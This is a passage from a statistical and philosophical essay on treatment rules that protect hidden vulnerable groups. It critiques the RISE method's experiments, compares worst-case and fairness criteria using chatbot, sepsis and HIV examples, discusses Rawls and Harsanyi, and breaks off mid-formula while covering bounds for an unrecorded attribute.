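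| 0.5 | 17.4 / 17.4 | 17.8 / 18.1 | 24.0 / 24.0 |

The quantile-optimal rule's advantage over the mean-optimal rule is largest at low quantiles and disappears at the median, as Tan and colleagues expected. The change is abrupt because, by the formula, each rule ignores $X$ and gives everyone a single action. The quantile-optimal rule gives action $-1$ at the 0.1 and 0.25 quantiles, but at 0.5 it gives action 1, as the mean-optimal rule does.

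This also limits what the experiment can show about the flaw in the quantile step. At $\tau = 0.25$, action $-1$ leads by about 5 points on average, so a moderate error in the quantiles would not have changed the rule.

In another simulation, the outcome does not depend on $S$. All five rules average about 27.5 with a discrete $S$ and 27.3 with a continuous one, close to the best possible 27.6. The right action does vary with $X$ here, so this simulation is better evidence that RISE can learn a rule, and that using it lowers the average outcome only slightly when $S$ has no effect. The simulation is less informative about the minimum's downward bias, because that bias lowers both actions' scores by similar amounts and mostly cancels.

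Tan and colleagues then weakened the causal assumptions. To weaken positivity, they doubled the influence of $X$ and $S$ on who received which action. RISE scored 13.5 on the objective, 17.3 overall and 22.0 among the vulnerable, almost exactly as before. The change was mild, since all but a few percent of people still had between a 15% and a 95% chance of receiving action 1. To break unconfoundedness, they added random noise to one of the visible variables, and RISE's scores did not change. But both tests reuse Example 2, where the right rule is the same for everyone, so misreading a variable can hardly lead a method to the wrong rule.

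### Three applications

For the real data, Tan and colleagues repeatedly trained the rules on 80% of the people and tested them on the other 20%.

| Application and score | Naive network | Mean-optimal network | Naive tree | Mean-optimal tree | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training, objective | 5.26 | 5.22 | 4.97 | 5.03 | 5.43 |
| Job training, overall | 6.32 | 6.37 | 6.40 | 6.43 | 6.42 |
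| Job training, vulnerable | 6.33 | 6.37 | 6.38 | 6.40 | 6.42 |
| HIV, objective | 336.9 | 337.5 | 299.7 | 300.1 | 351.5 |
| HIV, overall | 353.5 | 355.9 | 356.9 | 357.1 | 351.8 |
| HIV, vulnerable | 357.5 | 359.1 | 350.7 | 352.7 | 363.1 |
| Sepsis, objective | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.836 |
| Sepsis, overall | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.972 |
| Sepsis, vulnerable | 0.905 | 0.908 | 0.848 | 0.875 | 0.923 |

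**Job training.** The National Supported Work programme was a randomised experiment in the 1970s that offered 6 to 18 months of training to people such as former drug addicts and juvenile delinquents. The data cover 445 people, of whom 185 received training. Age is the hidden attribute, and the visible information includes schooling, race, marital status and earlier earnings. The outcome is log(1978 earnings + $1).

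On that scale, someone with no earnings scores 0 and someone who earned \$5,000 scores 8.5, but doubling those earnings adds only 0.7. The score therefore mostly reflects whether people earned anything. RISE's lead of 0.17 on the objective equals the gain from moving two people in a hundred from no earnings to \$5,000. Among the vulnerable, it leads the best rival by a negligible 0.02.

The HIV treatment experiment used data from 1,046 patients in two arms of a randomised trial, ACTG175. Both arms received zidovudine, one with didanosine and the other with zalcitabine. The outcome is the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, about 96 weeks later. The hidden attribute is the initial count of CD8 cells, another type of immune cell, which clinics may not measure at routine visits.

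RISE has the lowest overall average of the five rules, 5 cells below the mean-optimal tree, but the highest average among vulnerable patients, 4 cells above the next-best rule. However, the vulnerable patients end up with more CD4 cells than the average patient under RISE and both networks, so being vulnerable in this sense does not mean being the sickest. It is also unclear which treatment RISE usually assigns to younger patients with high CD4 counts, because action 1 is the zalcitabine combination in the main text and the didanosine combination in the appendix.

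**Sepsis.** The third data set covers 6,539 patients at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's hospitals, whose treatment was not randomised. The rule decides whether to give a patient vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. Blood lactate and the organ-failure score are hidden, and the outcome is survival. RISE scores 0.836 on the objective, against 0.803 for the best rival. Overall survival is 97.2% under RISE and 98.4% under the mean-optimal tree.

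Taken at face value, those figures count against RISE, because switching to it from the mean-optimal tree would lead to 12 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Survival among the vulnerable would rise from 87.5% to 92.3%, but they can be at most about 13% of patients. (If there were more of them, the tree's overall survival rate of 98.4% would require more than 100% of the others to survive.) So for every 1,000 patients, RISE would save up to 6 more of the vulnerable and lose between 12 and 18 more of everyone else.

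There are good reasons to doubt the figures. In the two randomised trials, the overall averages come from the recorded outcomes of people whose treatment happened to match the rule. In the sepsis data they are predictions from an outcome model, so any error in the model affects the score. Doctors give vasopressors mainly to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, but blood pressure is not among the 14 visible variables. It is reflected at most in the organ-failure score, which the analysis reduces to two levels. If treated patients were sicker in ways that the data do not record, the drugs will look worse than they are. The 24-hour window can make the drugs look better than they are, because patients who die in the first few hours have less time to receive them. Tan notes in her dissertation that researchers understand little about how bad the results can get when unconfoundedness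 fails.

Tan and colleagues also don't report the survival that the doctors achieved, or the survival expected if every patient or no patient received vasopressors. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether any of the five rules would improve on current practice.

In the sepsis data, RISE also has higher overall survival than the mean-optimal network. The workshop paper presents this, and a similar result in the job-training data, as further evidence for the method. However, a well-estimated mean-optimal rule cannot have a lower average than RISE, so it is more likely that the network failed to learn the mean-optimal rule, as in Example 1. The tree has the higher overall average in both data sets.

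### How far to trust the numbers

The printed standard errors for the real data are too small. Tan and colleagues split each data set 100 times and divided the spread of the scores by 10, the square root of 100, as if each split were a new sample. But the splits reuse the same people, so running 10,000 of them would shrink the figure by another factor of 10 without adding any data. When each test set is a fifth of the data, the spread between splits is roughly twice the standard error for the full data set, so the printed figure is about a fifth of what it should be. For overall averages, a more realistic standard error is around 0.2 in the job-training data and 9 cells in the HIV data. Comparisons between rules can be somewhat more precise, because the rules often agree about the same people, but the differences in overall and vulnerable averages in those two trials are well within sampling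 error.

The choice of hidden attributes also favours the method. Tan and colleagues picked age and CD8 count partly because an exploratory analysis suggested that they change the treatment's effect. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means the results do not show how much RISE would gain with an attribute chosen in advance.

The versions of the work disagree in places. The workshop paper describes 5,000 training and 5,000 test cases, yet its scores for both networks in the two main simulations match the conference paper's to the last digit. Either one description is wrong or Tan and colleagues did not rerun those baselines. They did change RISE's scores for a continuous $S$, and its objective in Example 1 rose from 10.3 to 12.2. In the sepsis application, the workshop paper has an objective of 0.771 for RISE and 0.752 for the networks, compared with 0.836 and 0.803 later. The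 overall survival rates are nevertheless identical. The outcome is survival to day 90 in the workshop paper and the dissertation, but hospital survival in the conference paper.

Outsiders could settle some of this, because Tan and colleagues have published their code and the job-training and HIV data are public, though the sepsis data are proprietary. No independent replication or new application appears to have been published by December 2026, and nobody has yet used a RISE rule to choose treatment for new patients. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, pursue a closely related aim, maximising the average outcome of the worst-off group, but they considered no earlier method a suitable baseline and so did not compare theirs with RISE. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2025), in *Leave No One Undermined*, cite the sepsis problem as motivation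 but apply their own criterion to data from a job-training study and a stroke trial.

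## Which worst case should be protected?

At each $X$, the infimum-optimal rule protects the people for whom an action would turn out worst. Other criteria also guard against bad outcomes but count them differently, and they select different actions on the running four-column table. Better data would not resolve this difference, because every number in the table is already known.

Let $m_a(x,s)$ be the expected outcome in one cell of the table, for people with $X=x$ and $S=s$ who get action $a$. The infimum criterion scores an action by $\min_s m_a(x,s)$, and the quantile criterion scores it by the level-$\tau$ quantile of $m_a(x,S)$ among people with $X=x$. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average among the worst-off fraction $\alpha$, is

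$$\sup_{c}\Big\{c-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E_{S\mid X=x}\big[\max(c-m_a(x,S),\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $c$ is the quantile at level $\alpha$, and the subtracted term measures how far people below that cut-off fall short of it. *On Robustness of Individualized Decision Rules* (Qi, Pang and Liu, 2022) applies this formula to the outcomes of a whole population rather than separately at each $X$. They prefer it to a quantile because a quantile stays the same whether an HIV patient below the cut-off has a CD4 count of 400 or 50. A quantile can also jump when its level changes slightly, but CVaR cannot.

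Minimax regret scores an action by its largest shortfall from the best action for the person's true $S$:

$$\max_s\Big[\max_{a'} m_{a'}(x,s)-m_a(x,s)\Big].$$

Minimax regret chooses the action with the lowest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best available one. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) recommends this criterion as a way to avoid the "ultra-pessimism" of maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst case. An outcome that would be equally bad under every action adds nothing to regret.

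| Criterion | $X \le 0.5$: score of action 1 / action $-1$ | $X > 0.5$: score of action 1 / action $-1$ | Actions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15 / 12 | 14 / 16 | $1$, then $-1$ |
| Infimum | 0 / 11 | 13 / 5 | $-1$, then $1$ |
| Quantile, $\tau=0.25$ | 0 / 11 | 13 / 5 | $-1$, then $1$ |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.25$ | 0 / 11 | 13 / 5 | $-1$, then $1$ |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 13 / 19 | 14 / 10 | $1$, then $-1$ |

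The quantile and CVaR agree with the infimum here only because the hidden groups are equally large, so the worst-off quarter all come from one cell. CVaR switches to the mean's choices once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.83. The quantile switches once $\tau$ exceeds 0.5, where it depends on each action's best cell instead of its worst.

Minimax regret makes the same choices as the mean in both halves. With two hidden groups, minimax regret compares what healthy users gain from the direct answer (19) with what ill users lose (13). The mean compares the same two numbers, weighted by each group's share. Minimax regret therefore always chooses the action the mean would choose if the two groups were the same size.

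### Protecting cells or protecting groups

The remaining criterion, worst-group value, cannot score actions separately at each $X$, because it averages over $X$ before it looks for the worst case:

$$\max_d\;\min_s\;E_{X\mid S=s}\big[m_{d(X)}(X,s)\big].$$

Frauen and colleagues call this max-min fairness. The next table applies it to the four rules that give everyone in the same half the same action.

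| Rule | Average, $S=0$ | Average, $S=1$ | Overall average | Lowest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-optimal ($1$, then $-1$) | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Infimum-optimal ($-1$, then $1$) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Action 1 for everyone | 22.5 | 6.5 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Action $-1$ for everyone | 8 | 20 | 14 | 5 |

Under the infimum-optimal rule, both groups average 13. Under the mean-optimal rule, healthy users average 17.5 and ill users 13.5. Each group therefore does worse on average under the infimum-optimal rule, which is supposed to protect it.

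This is because the infimum-optimal rule protects cells. Ill users gain 13 points from it when $X \le 0.5$ but lose 14 when $X > 0.5$, where it protects healthy users instead. Users who knew whether they were ill, but not their value of $X$, would all prefer the mean-optimal rule.

Which unit to protect depends on whether a person's gains can make up for their own losses. A chatbot user may send hundreds of messages in a year, some with $X \le 0.5$ and some with $X > 0.5$. If the outcomes add up, each user ends the year near their group's average, and the infimum-optimal rule leaves nearly everyone worse off. A patient with sepsis has one $X$ and gets one decision. Good results for other patients with the same lactate level do not help that patient, so protecting the cell makes sense. It also makes sense for a chatbot when a single reply can do lasting damage, since twenty good answers afterwards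 would not undo an ill user's relapse.

Averaging over everyone offsets one person's harm with another person's benefit. People who object to it for that reason should also object to averaging within a group. The mean-optimal rule has the higher worst-group value because ill users with $X > 0.5$ do very well, while those with $X \le 0.5$ get 0.

Maximizing worst-group value can also lead to arbitrary distinctions. Because $X$ is continuous, a rule can divide each half further, and the highest attainable worst-group value is 15.125. Both groups would average this value if a developer gave the direct answer when $X \le 0.375$, the cautious answer when $0.375 < X \le 0.5$, and action $-1$ when $X > 0.5$. Ill users just below 0.375 would then get 0 and those just above it would get 13, even though nothing about the users changes at that point.

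All these conflicts arise because the rule must give both groups the same action. Frauen and colleagues prove that when rules may use $S$, a single rule maximises both the worst group's average and the overall average. In the table, that rule gives each person the better action for their own $S$, and the groups average 22.5 and 20.

### Drawing lots

A lottery can raise the lowest expected outcome. If one in sixteen users with $X \le 0.5$ is randomly chosen to get the direct answer, the expected outcome is 12.19 for both groups, compared with 11 for healthy users when everyone receives the cautious answer.

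Among 1,600 such users, half of them ill, the lottery gives the direct answer to 50 healthy people and 50 ill ones. Each healthy recipient goes from 11 to 30, and each ill recipient goes from 13 to 0. The floor rises because healthy users are the worst-off group under the cautious answer, and the lottery improves their prospects. It does so by exposing some ill users to the harm that the cautious answer was meant to prevent.

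If the reason for a worst-case rule is that one person's gain does not excuse another's serious harm, the lottery defeats the rule's purpose, because the developer could have given all of those 50 ill users the cautious answer. A defender of the lottery can reply that each of them had an expected outcome of 12.19 before the draw. The infimum-optimal rule also relies on expected outcomes and accepts that some people in a cell will be unlucky. But the developer creates the lottery, while nobody chooses the bad luck under the infimum-optimal rule. The lottery is easier to accept when the stakes are small or when a bad draw can be put right later.

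Chatbots pose a further difficulty because users can ask again. If each reply independently has a 1 in 16 chance of giving the direct answer, a user who asks sixteen times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. Ill users who want approval for restricting their food may be the most persistent.

Minimax regret calls for much more randomising. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, with two actions and real doubt about which is better, the minimax-regret solution always mixes them. If $M_1$ is the most that action 1 can gain over action $-1$ in any state, and $M_{-1}$ the most that action $-1$ can gain over action 1, the mixture gives action 1 with probability

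$$\frac{M_1}{M_1+M_{-1}}, \qquad\text{with largest regret}\qquad \frac{M_1M_{-1}}{M_1+M_{-1}}.$$

For $X \le 0.5$, the gains are 19 and 13. The mixture gives 59% of users the direct answer and lowers the largest regret from 13 to 7.7. It also leaves ill users with an expected outcome of 5.3.

Economists developed this theory for a different problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) considers a planner who does not know which of two treatments is better on average for a whole population. If everyone gets the same treatment, everyone may get the wrong one. Splitting the population limits the damage in either case, much as holding two assets limits an investor's losses. With a hidden attribute, the developer already knows that half the users are ill and what each answer does to them, so a lottery only changes who bears a known harm and does not protect anyone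 against uncertainty about the population.

Laws or norms may rule out such a split anyway. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that planners must often follow the principle of "equal treatment of equals", and two users with the same $X$ are equals as far as the developer can tell.

### When the vulnerable group is small

If 1% of the users with $X \le 0.5$ are ill, the direct answer averages 29.7 points and the cautious one 11.02, so the infimum-optimal rule loses about 18.7 points per user by choosing the cautious answer. Out of every 1,000 of these users, the 10 who are ill gain 13 points each and the 990 who are healthy lose 19 each.

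A quantile-optimal rule at $\tau=0.25$ gives everyone the direct answer, and would do so even if that answer killed the ill users.

The criteria switch to the cautious answer at very different shares of ill users.

| Criterion | Share of ill users at which it favours the cautious answer |
|---|---|
| Infimum | Any share above zero |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.25$ | Above 15.8% |
| Quantile, $\tau = 0.25$ | 25% or more |
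| Mean | Above 59.4% |
| Minimax regret | None |

In effect, $\tau$ is the size of the largest group a decision-maker is willing to neglect. At the level Tan and colleagues use in their main analyses, an action can ruin nearly a quarter of the people with a given $X$ without lowering its score. To protect a group that makes up 1% of those people, an analyst has to set $\tau$ at 0.01 or lower, and the rule then gives up the same 18.7 points as the infimum-optimal rule. No value of $\tau$ gives partial protection in this example, because the quantile for the direct answer is either 0 or 30.

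CVaR depends on both how many people are harmed and how badly. At $\alpha=0.25$ it equals the lowest average that reweighting people can produce if nobody's weight more than quadruples. If 1% of users are ill, they can therefore count as 4%, which gives the direct answer a score of 28.8. CVaR would favour the cautious answer if the ill users' outcome under the direct one fell from 0 to below about $-445$. The mean would favour it only if that outcome fell below about $-1{,}870$, and the quantile would still favour the direct answer however far it fell.

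The relevant share is a group's share of the people with the same $X$, which may be very different from its share of the whole population. People with eating disorders might be 1% of a chatbot's users but 30% of those who ask how to get through a three-day fast. A quantile-optimal rule at $\tau=0.25$ would protect them when they ask about the fast, but not when they ask about lunch in the same way as everyone else. Groups harmed by the same reply also count together. If a reply is dangerous for people with diabetes, people with eating disorders and people on a certain drug, and each group makes up 3% of those asking, a rule at $\tau=0.05$ will account for the harm even though no single group reaches 5%.

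A decision-maker can also maximize the average subject to a floor. *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* does this with a floor on a low quantile of the outcome. In the original table, a floor of 5 on every cell leads to action $-1$ for everyone and lowers the overall average from 15.5 to 14. A floor of 11 leads to the infimum-optimal rule and an average of 13. But a floor on every cell gives rare groups as much influence as the infimum does. Even when only 1% are ill, any floor above 0 forces the cautious answer on everyone with $X \le 0.5$.

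A worst-case criterion can rate every option equally when it is applied to a quantile of the outcome and the population is unknown. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) considers a decision-maker who has a limited sample of treated and untreated people and cares about a quantile of the outcome. In this setting, every treatment rule has the same maximum regret, including rules that treat everyone or no one regardless of the data. Maximin also rates all the rules equally. The worst case here is taken over every population that might have produced the sample, a much broader set than the possible values of an attribute whose effects the analyst has measured.

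### Requiring similar decisions for each group

Much of the literature on fair algorithms looks at who gets which decision rather than at who ends up worst off. Its usual requirement is demographic parity, under which each action must be equally common in every group:

$$P\big(d=a \mid S=s\big)=P\big(d=a\mid S=s'\big)\quad\text{for all } a, s, s'.$$

Parity does not require the action to be equally good for both groups. In the running table, $S$ is independent of $X$, so every rule that uses only $X$ satisfies parity exactly. The mean-optimal rule gives action 1 to half the healthy users and half the ill ones, but ill users with $X \le 0.5$ still get 0.

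When $X$ does contain hints about $S$, parity can prevent a rule from using them. Suppose 80% of ill users and 10% of healthy users write in the jargon of an eating-disorder forum. A chatbot that answers cautiously whenever a user writes in this jargon will do so for 80% of ill users and 10% of healthy ones. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) measures such disparities on a scale from 0 to 1, and this rule would score 0.7. Its method trains rules to lower that score, which here would mean giving cautious answers to fewer ill users or to more healthy ones.

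Parity fits cases where the decision is a benefit that everyone wants, or where the recorded outcomes are themselves prejudiced. *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity* (Cui, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of prejudiced outcomes. A programme should offer free medical care to people whose visible measure $X_1$ exceeds 3, but a biased physician scores minority patients too low, so the data suggest a threshold of 4 for them. A worst-case rule treats these scores as accurate, and the infimum-optimal rule sets the threshold at 3.5 for everybody. The best rule under parity sets it at $3+p$, where $p$ is the minority's share, or 3.2 if one person in five belongs to the minority. Parity removes the difference between the groups and, with that share, leaves a smaller error than the infimum-optimal rule.

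Cui and colleagues also give a conditional version, which requires parity only among people who share a feature that a policymaker accepts as a legitimate reason for different treatment. A lender could then treat applicants with different credit grades differently, but not men and women with the same grade. However, their optimal rule uses $S$ to adjust the threshold for each group, so a decision-maker who cannot see $S$, or may not use it, cannot apply the rule.

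### Rawls and Harsanyi

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, points out that maximin can refer to "two very different things". One is a rule for choosing under uncertainty by preparing for the worst. The other is a standard of equity for judging an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare.

The case for the infimum-optimal rule has to rest mainly on equity, because the argument for maximin as a response to uncertainty gives it little support. RISE needs $S$ in its training data, so the analyst can estimate how common each value of $S$ is at each $X$ and has no reason to act as if this were unknown. The uncertainty argument is stronger if the rule will serve a population where these shares are unknown, or if nobody recorded $S$ and the data yield only bounds.

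Rawls, a political philosopher, developed the equity standard for the basic institutions of a society. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) sets out Rawls's argument before attacking it. In Rawls's thought experiment, people agree on institutions behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, class or talents. Any of them might turn out to be the worst-off, so they judge each arrangement from that position. Rawls calls the result the difference principle. He adds an argument from Kant that sacrificing one person's interests to a greater total of satisfaction treats that person merely as a means.

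Rawls's later defence relies on reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measures people's gains relative to an equal division of income and wealth. Gains measured relative to an existing unjust society would reflect the bargaining power that past injustice gave some people. The infimum-optimal rule has no such starting point, since it compares only the levels people reach.

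Harsanyi had used the same imagined choice before Rawls did, but drew the opposite conclusion. He held that someone who might be anybody should give every position equal weight and choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. He argues that preparing only for the worst is irrational, and illustrates this with a choice between two jobs. A New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rejects that job however unlikely a crash is. The infimum-optimal rule ignores probability in the same way when 1% of users are ill.

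However, the traveller who risks dying on the flight is also the one who would enjoy the job. When users get the direct answer, the healthy ones take no risk and the ill ones bear the harm. A traveller's reasons for accepting a small risk do not automatically justify imposing a sure loss on a small group.

Harsanyi has other examples that do involve different people. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. To turn this into a problem with a hidden attribute, suppose a doctor cannot tell whether a patient has the cancer and must choose between two treatments. One gives 40 years to patients without cancer and two months to those with it. The other gives 5 years and four months respectively. The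 infimum-optimal treatment is the second, for everyone, because only the cancer patients' results enter the comparison. Minimax regret selects the first, since the most it can cost anyone is two months. (Scoring gains instead of levels can change the infimum's choice as well.)

The worst-off group gets absolute priority, however little it has to gain. Suppose action 1 gives both hidden groups 12.1, while action $-1$ gives one group 12 and the other 30. The infimum-optimal rule picks action 1, which gives up 17.9 points for one group to gain 0.1 for the other. If both actions had a minimum of exactly 12, the classifier of Tan and colleagues would assign one at random. A refinement that Harsanyi attributes to Rawls breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst position, so it would select action $-1$, but it would still pick action 1 in the original example because the minimums differ.

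Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and that he did not intend it for a doctor's treatment decisions, which is a reason not to cite him in support of a treatment rule for sepsis. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that scale is irrelevant. He argued that a health service allocating staff between curable and hopeless patients faces the doctor's choice several hundred thousand times, and he asked at what number of people the moral principles change. The question is hard for a chatbot developer to answer, because a single policy on weight-loss questions applies the same small decision to an enormous number of people. A defender of Rawls could reply that the kind of thing being judged matters more than the number of people affected, since nobody can opt out of a society's basic institutions.

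The argument from Kant is not decisive either. Harsanyi objects that denying someone a resource because another person needs it more does not use anyone as a means. If it did, denying healthy users a large benefit to give ill users a trivial one would use the healthy even more. This objection is convincing when the worst-off would gain little. It is weaker when the ill lose 13 points and the healthy gain 19, and no formula determines how to weigh that loss against that gain.

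Harsanyi accepts maximin as a practical approximation in studies of taxation, because it requires less detailed comparison of different people's utilities. The infimum-optimal rule similarly requires no estimate of how common each hidden value is. This is convenient when the estimate would be poor, but when good data are available, the rule discards information.

### Priority without a veto, and levelling down

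One can give more weight to the worse-off without letting their interests settle every choice. Parfit (1997) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who can give one child a larger benefit or a worse-off child a smaller one. Nagel thinks helping the worse-off child is more urgent. What Parfit calls the priority view holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a smaller one to someone worse off.

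A simple way to apply this to the table is to average the square roots of the outcomes, so that a point gained near 0 counts for more than one gained near 30. With equal groups, the cautious answer scores 3.46 and the direct one 2.74. For $X>0.5$, action 1 scores slightly higher, at 3.74 to 3.72, so the choices match the infimum-optimal rule. But the cautious answer scores higher only when more than 37% of the users with $X \le 0.5$ are ill, and with 1% ill the direct answer scores much higher. A function that rises more steeply near 0 would favour caution at smaller shares, and whoever picks the function has to defend how much extra weight it gives to gains near 0.

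Equality is a different aim from priority, and it faces an objection that Temkin examines in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. In a world where half the people are blind, blinding the others would increase equality but benefit no one. If equality is valuable in itself, this change would be an improvement in at least one respect, a conclusion many people find absurd or abominable.

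Some egalitarians reply that blinding people would still be worse overall, since equality is only one value among several. Parfit (2012) thinks this does not answer the objection, because a theory can also be wrong to call an outcome better in even one respect. Temkin accepts that levelling down can be better in one respect and still be a terrible thing to do. He rejects the objection's assumption that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody, and thinks it fails in other cases too. A policy that leads to different people being born, with worse lives than others would have had, may be a worse choice even though it is worse for no particular person. It also seems bad if wicked people fare better than good ones, even where no one would gain from a change.

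Some fairness constraints do level down. Frauen and colleagues define envy-free fairness as a limit on the gap between the groups' average outcomes. If a developer must choose among the four simple rules and the limit is below 4 points, the constraint allows only the infimum-optimal rule, which gives both groups an average of 13. It rules out the mean-optimal rule, which would give both groups higher averages, 17.5 for one and 13.5 for the other.

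The infimum-optimal rule also produces 13 and 13, although equality is not its objective. If one action is better than another for every hidden value at some $X$, its minimum is higher too, so the rule never makes everyone with that $X$ worse off just to equalize results. It does benefit the people it raises from 0 to 13, and both group averages fall only because other members of the same groups are worse off.

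## What can be learned when the hidden attribute was never recorded?

RISE compares the expected outcomes of hidden groups, so it cannot run on a chatbot developer's usual logs, which do not record $S$. Other methods that use group labels also depend on having them. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) hid records of race and sex from several fairness methods. When no labels were left, the methods reduced to ordinary training, which minimises the average error.

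An analyst who has no record of $S$ can guess it or use information about it from another data set. They can also assume a limit on how strongly $S$ influenced past decisions, or look for the worst-affected part of the population without knowing what distinguishes it. Most of these methods give a range rather than a single number, and collecting more of the same data does not eliminate the range.

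### Guessing the attribute or borrowing it from other data

US lenders may not ask applicants for their race on most loans other than mortgages, so auditors guess it from surnames and addresses. A federal regulator used such guesses to support a case that Ally Bank settled for \$98 million. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) treats the task as combining two data sets. One contains a proxy and the outcomes, and the other contains the same proxy and the attribute, but auditors cannot match individuals across the two.

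Suppose 1,000 users got the direct answer to a weight-loss question. Chat logs record which of them used the jargon of an eating-disorder forum and whose health deteriorated. A separate survey of similar users gives the share who are ill among those who use the jargon and among those who don't.

| | Users | Deteriorated (logs) | Ill (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum jargon | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| No jargon | 950 | 38 | 10 |

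Among the 50 jargon users, 30 deteriorated and 40 are ill, so at least 20 and at most 30 are both. Among the rest, the overlap is between 0 and 10. Between 20 and 40 of the 50 ill users therefore deteriorated, which is 40% to 80%. For the healthy users the rate is between 2.9% and 5.1%. In general, with $D=1$ for a user who deteriorates,

$$\max\{0,\;P(D=1\mid x)+P(S=s\mid x)-1\}\;\le\;P(D=1,S=s\mid x)\;\le\;\min\{P(D=1\mid x),\;P(S=s\mid x)\}.$$

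Averaging each side over $x$ and dividing by $P(S=s)$ gives the range for a group's rate. Kallus and colleagues prove that no analysis of the same two data sets can narrow the resulting range for the difference between two groups without a further assumption. The range shrinks to a point only if, at each $x$, the proxy determines either the attribute or the outcome.

In the example, the difference between ill and healthy users is at least 35 and at most 77 percentage points. The range is wide but excludes zero, so the developer knows that ill users fare worse. Without the information about jargon, the logs and the survey would be consistent with any rate from 0 to 100% for ill users.

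Real proxies are often much weaker. Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications in which applicants had reported their race, with county and income as the proxies. Every range for a gap in approval rates contained the true value, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. A second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, used genetic markers, which predict race much better, and produced narrow ranges.

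Many audits nevertheless report a single number. One way to get it is to weight each person by their probability of belonging to each group. In the example, this gives deterioration rates of 49% for the ill and 4.6% for the healthy, a difference of 44 points. The calculation is correct if ill and healthy users with the same proxy value are equally likely to deteriorate. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for most proxies. If the proxy is the visible information $X$, the assumption also means that all hidden groups with the same $X$ fare equally well, which rules out the very harm that a worst-case rule is supposed to prevent.

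Another way is to give each person the more likely label. All the jargon users then count as ill and everyone else as healthy, and the difference becomes 56 points. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) examines this step on the census records of 30,162 people, treating their race as unobserved. Replacing probabilities with labels removed more than half the signal about one contrast between racial groups and about a tenth of the signal about another. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can treat the guessed groups alike without treating the true groups alike.

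The errors in such guesses are also systematic. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) links voter and insurance records from North Carolina and finds that errors in guessed race vary with a neighbourhood's racial make-up and economic conditions. A guess based on forum jargon would similarly miss ill users who have never visited the forum, some of whom may not know that they are ill. If these users react differently to the direct answer, auditors can infer little about them from results for users who use the jargon.

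The ranges avoid this problem only if the share of ill users at each proxy value is the same in both sources, which is doubtful when one source is a clinic's survey. Sources can also contradict each other. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes a way to find every joint distribution consistent with both a company's data and public data, and reports that useful estimates are possible even when their totals differ.

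### A guaranteed outcome for a group of known size

A worst-case rule requires a range for each group's average outcome under each action. If the developer knows what share of users are ill but not who they are, they can calculate this range from the distribution of outcomes. For example, if half the recipients of an answer are ill, the average outcome for ill recipients must be between the average for the worst-scoring half of all recipients and the average for the best-scoring half.

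For $X \le 0.5$ in the running table, suppose outcomes do not vary within a cell. Half the recipients of the direct answer then score 0 and half score 30, so the average for the ill is between 0 and 30. Recipients of the cautious answer score 11 or 13, so the average for the ill is between 11 and 13. Even without any recorded diagnoses, we therefore know that the ill average at least 11 with the cautious answer, whereas their average with the direct answer could be as low as 0.

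*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2026) applies this reasoning to another hidden group, the people who would enrol in a programme only if offered a place. Its method selects the rule with the highest guaranteed average outcome for that group. In three illustrative cases, using the full distribution of outcomes, instead of only their mean and range, narrowed the intervals by 36%, 50% and 69%. In the running table, knowing only that the averages are 15 and 12 on a scale from 0 to 30 would not rule out an outcome of 0 for the ill under either answer.

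The guarantee may be needlessly cautious, because both healthy and ill users may be among those with an outcome of zero after the direct answer. The calculation also assumes that past advisers ignored the illness when choosing an answer. If they gave the direct answer mainly to healthy users, we don't know what share of its recipients were ill, and the recipients' outcomes are weaker evidence about everyone else.

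### Limiting the influence of an unseen confounder

An observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers had to stop the hormone arm of a parallel randomised trial early because heart disease had become dangerously common in it. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses this case to show the danger of learning a decision rule from data with a hidden confounder. Kallus and Zhou propose assuming a limit on the confounder's influence, then choosing the rule that does best in the worst case within that limit.

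The assumption is the marginal sensitivity model. Let $e(x)$ be the share of people with visible information $x$ who received action 1, and $e(x,u)$ the share among those who also have the unrecorded trait $u$. The model requires that

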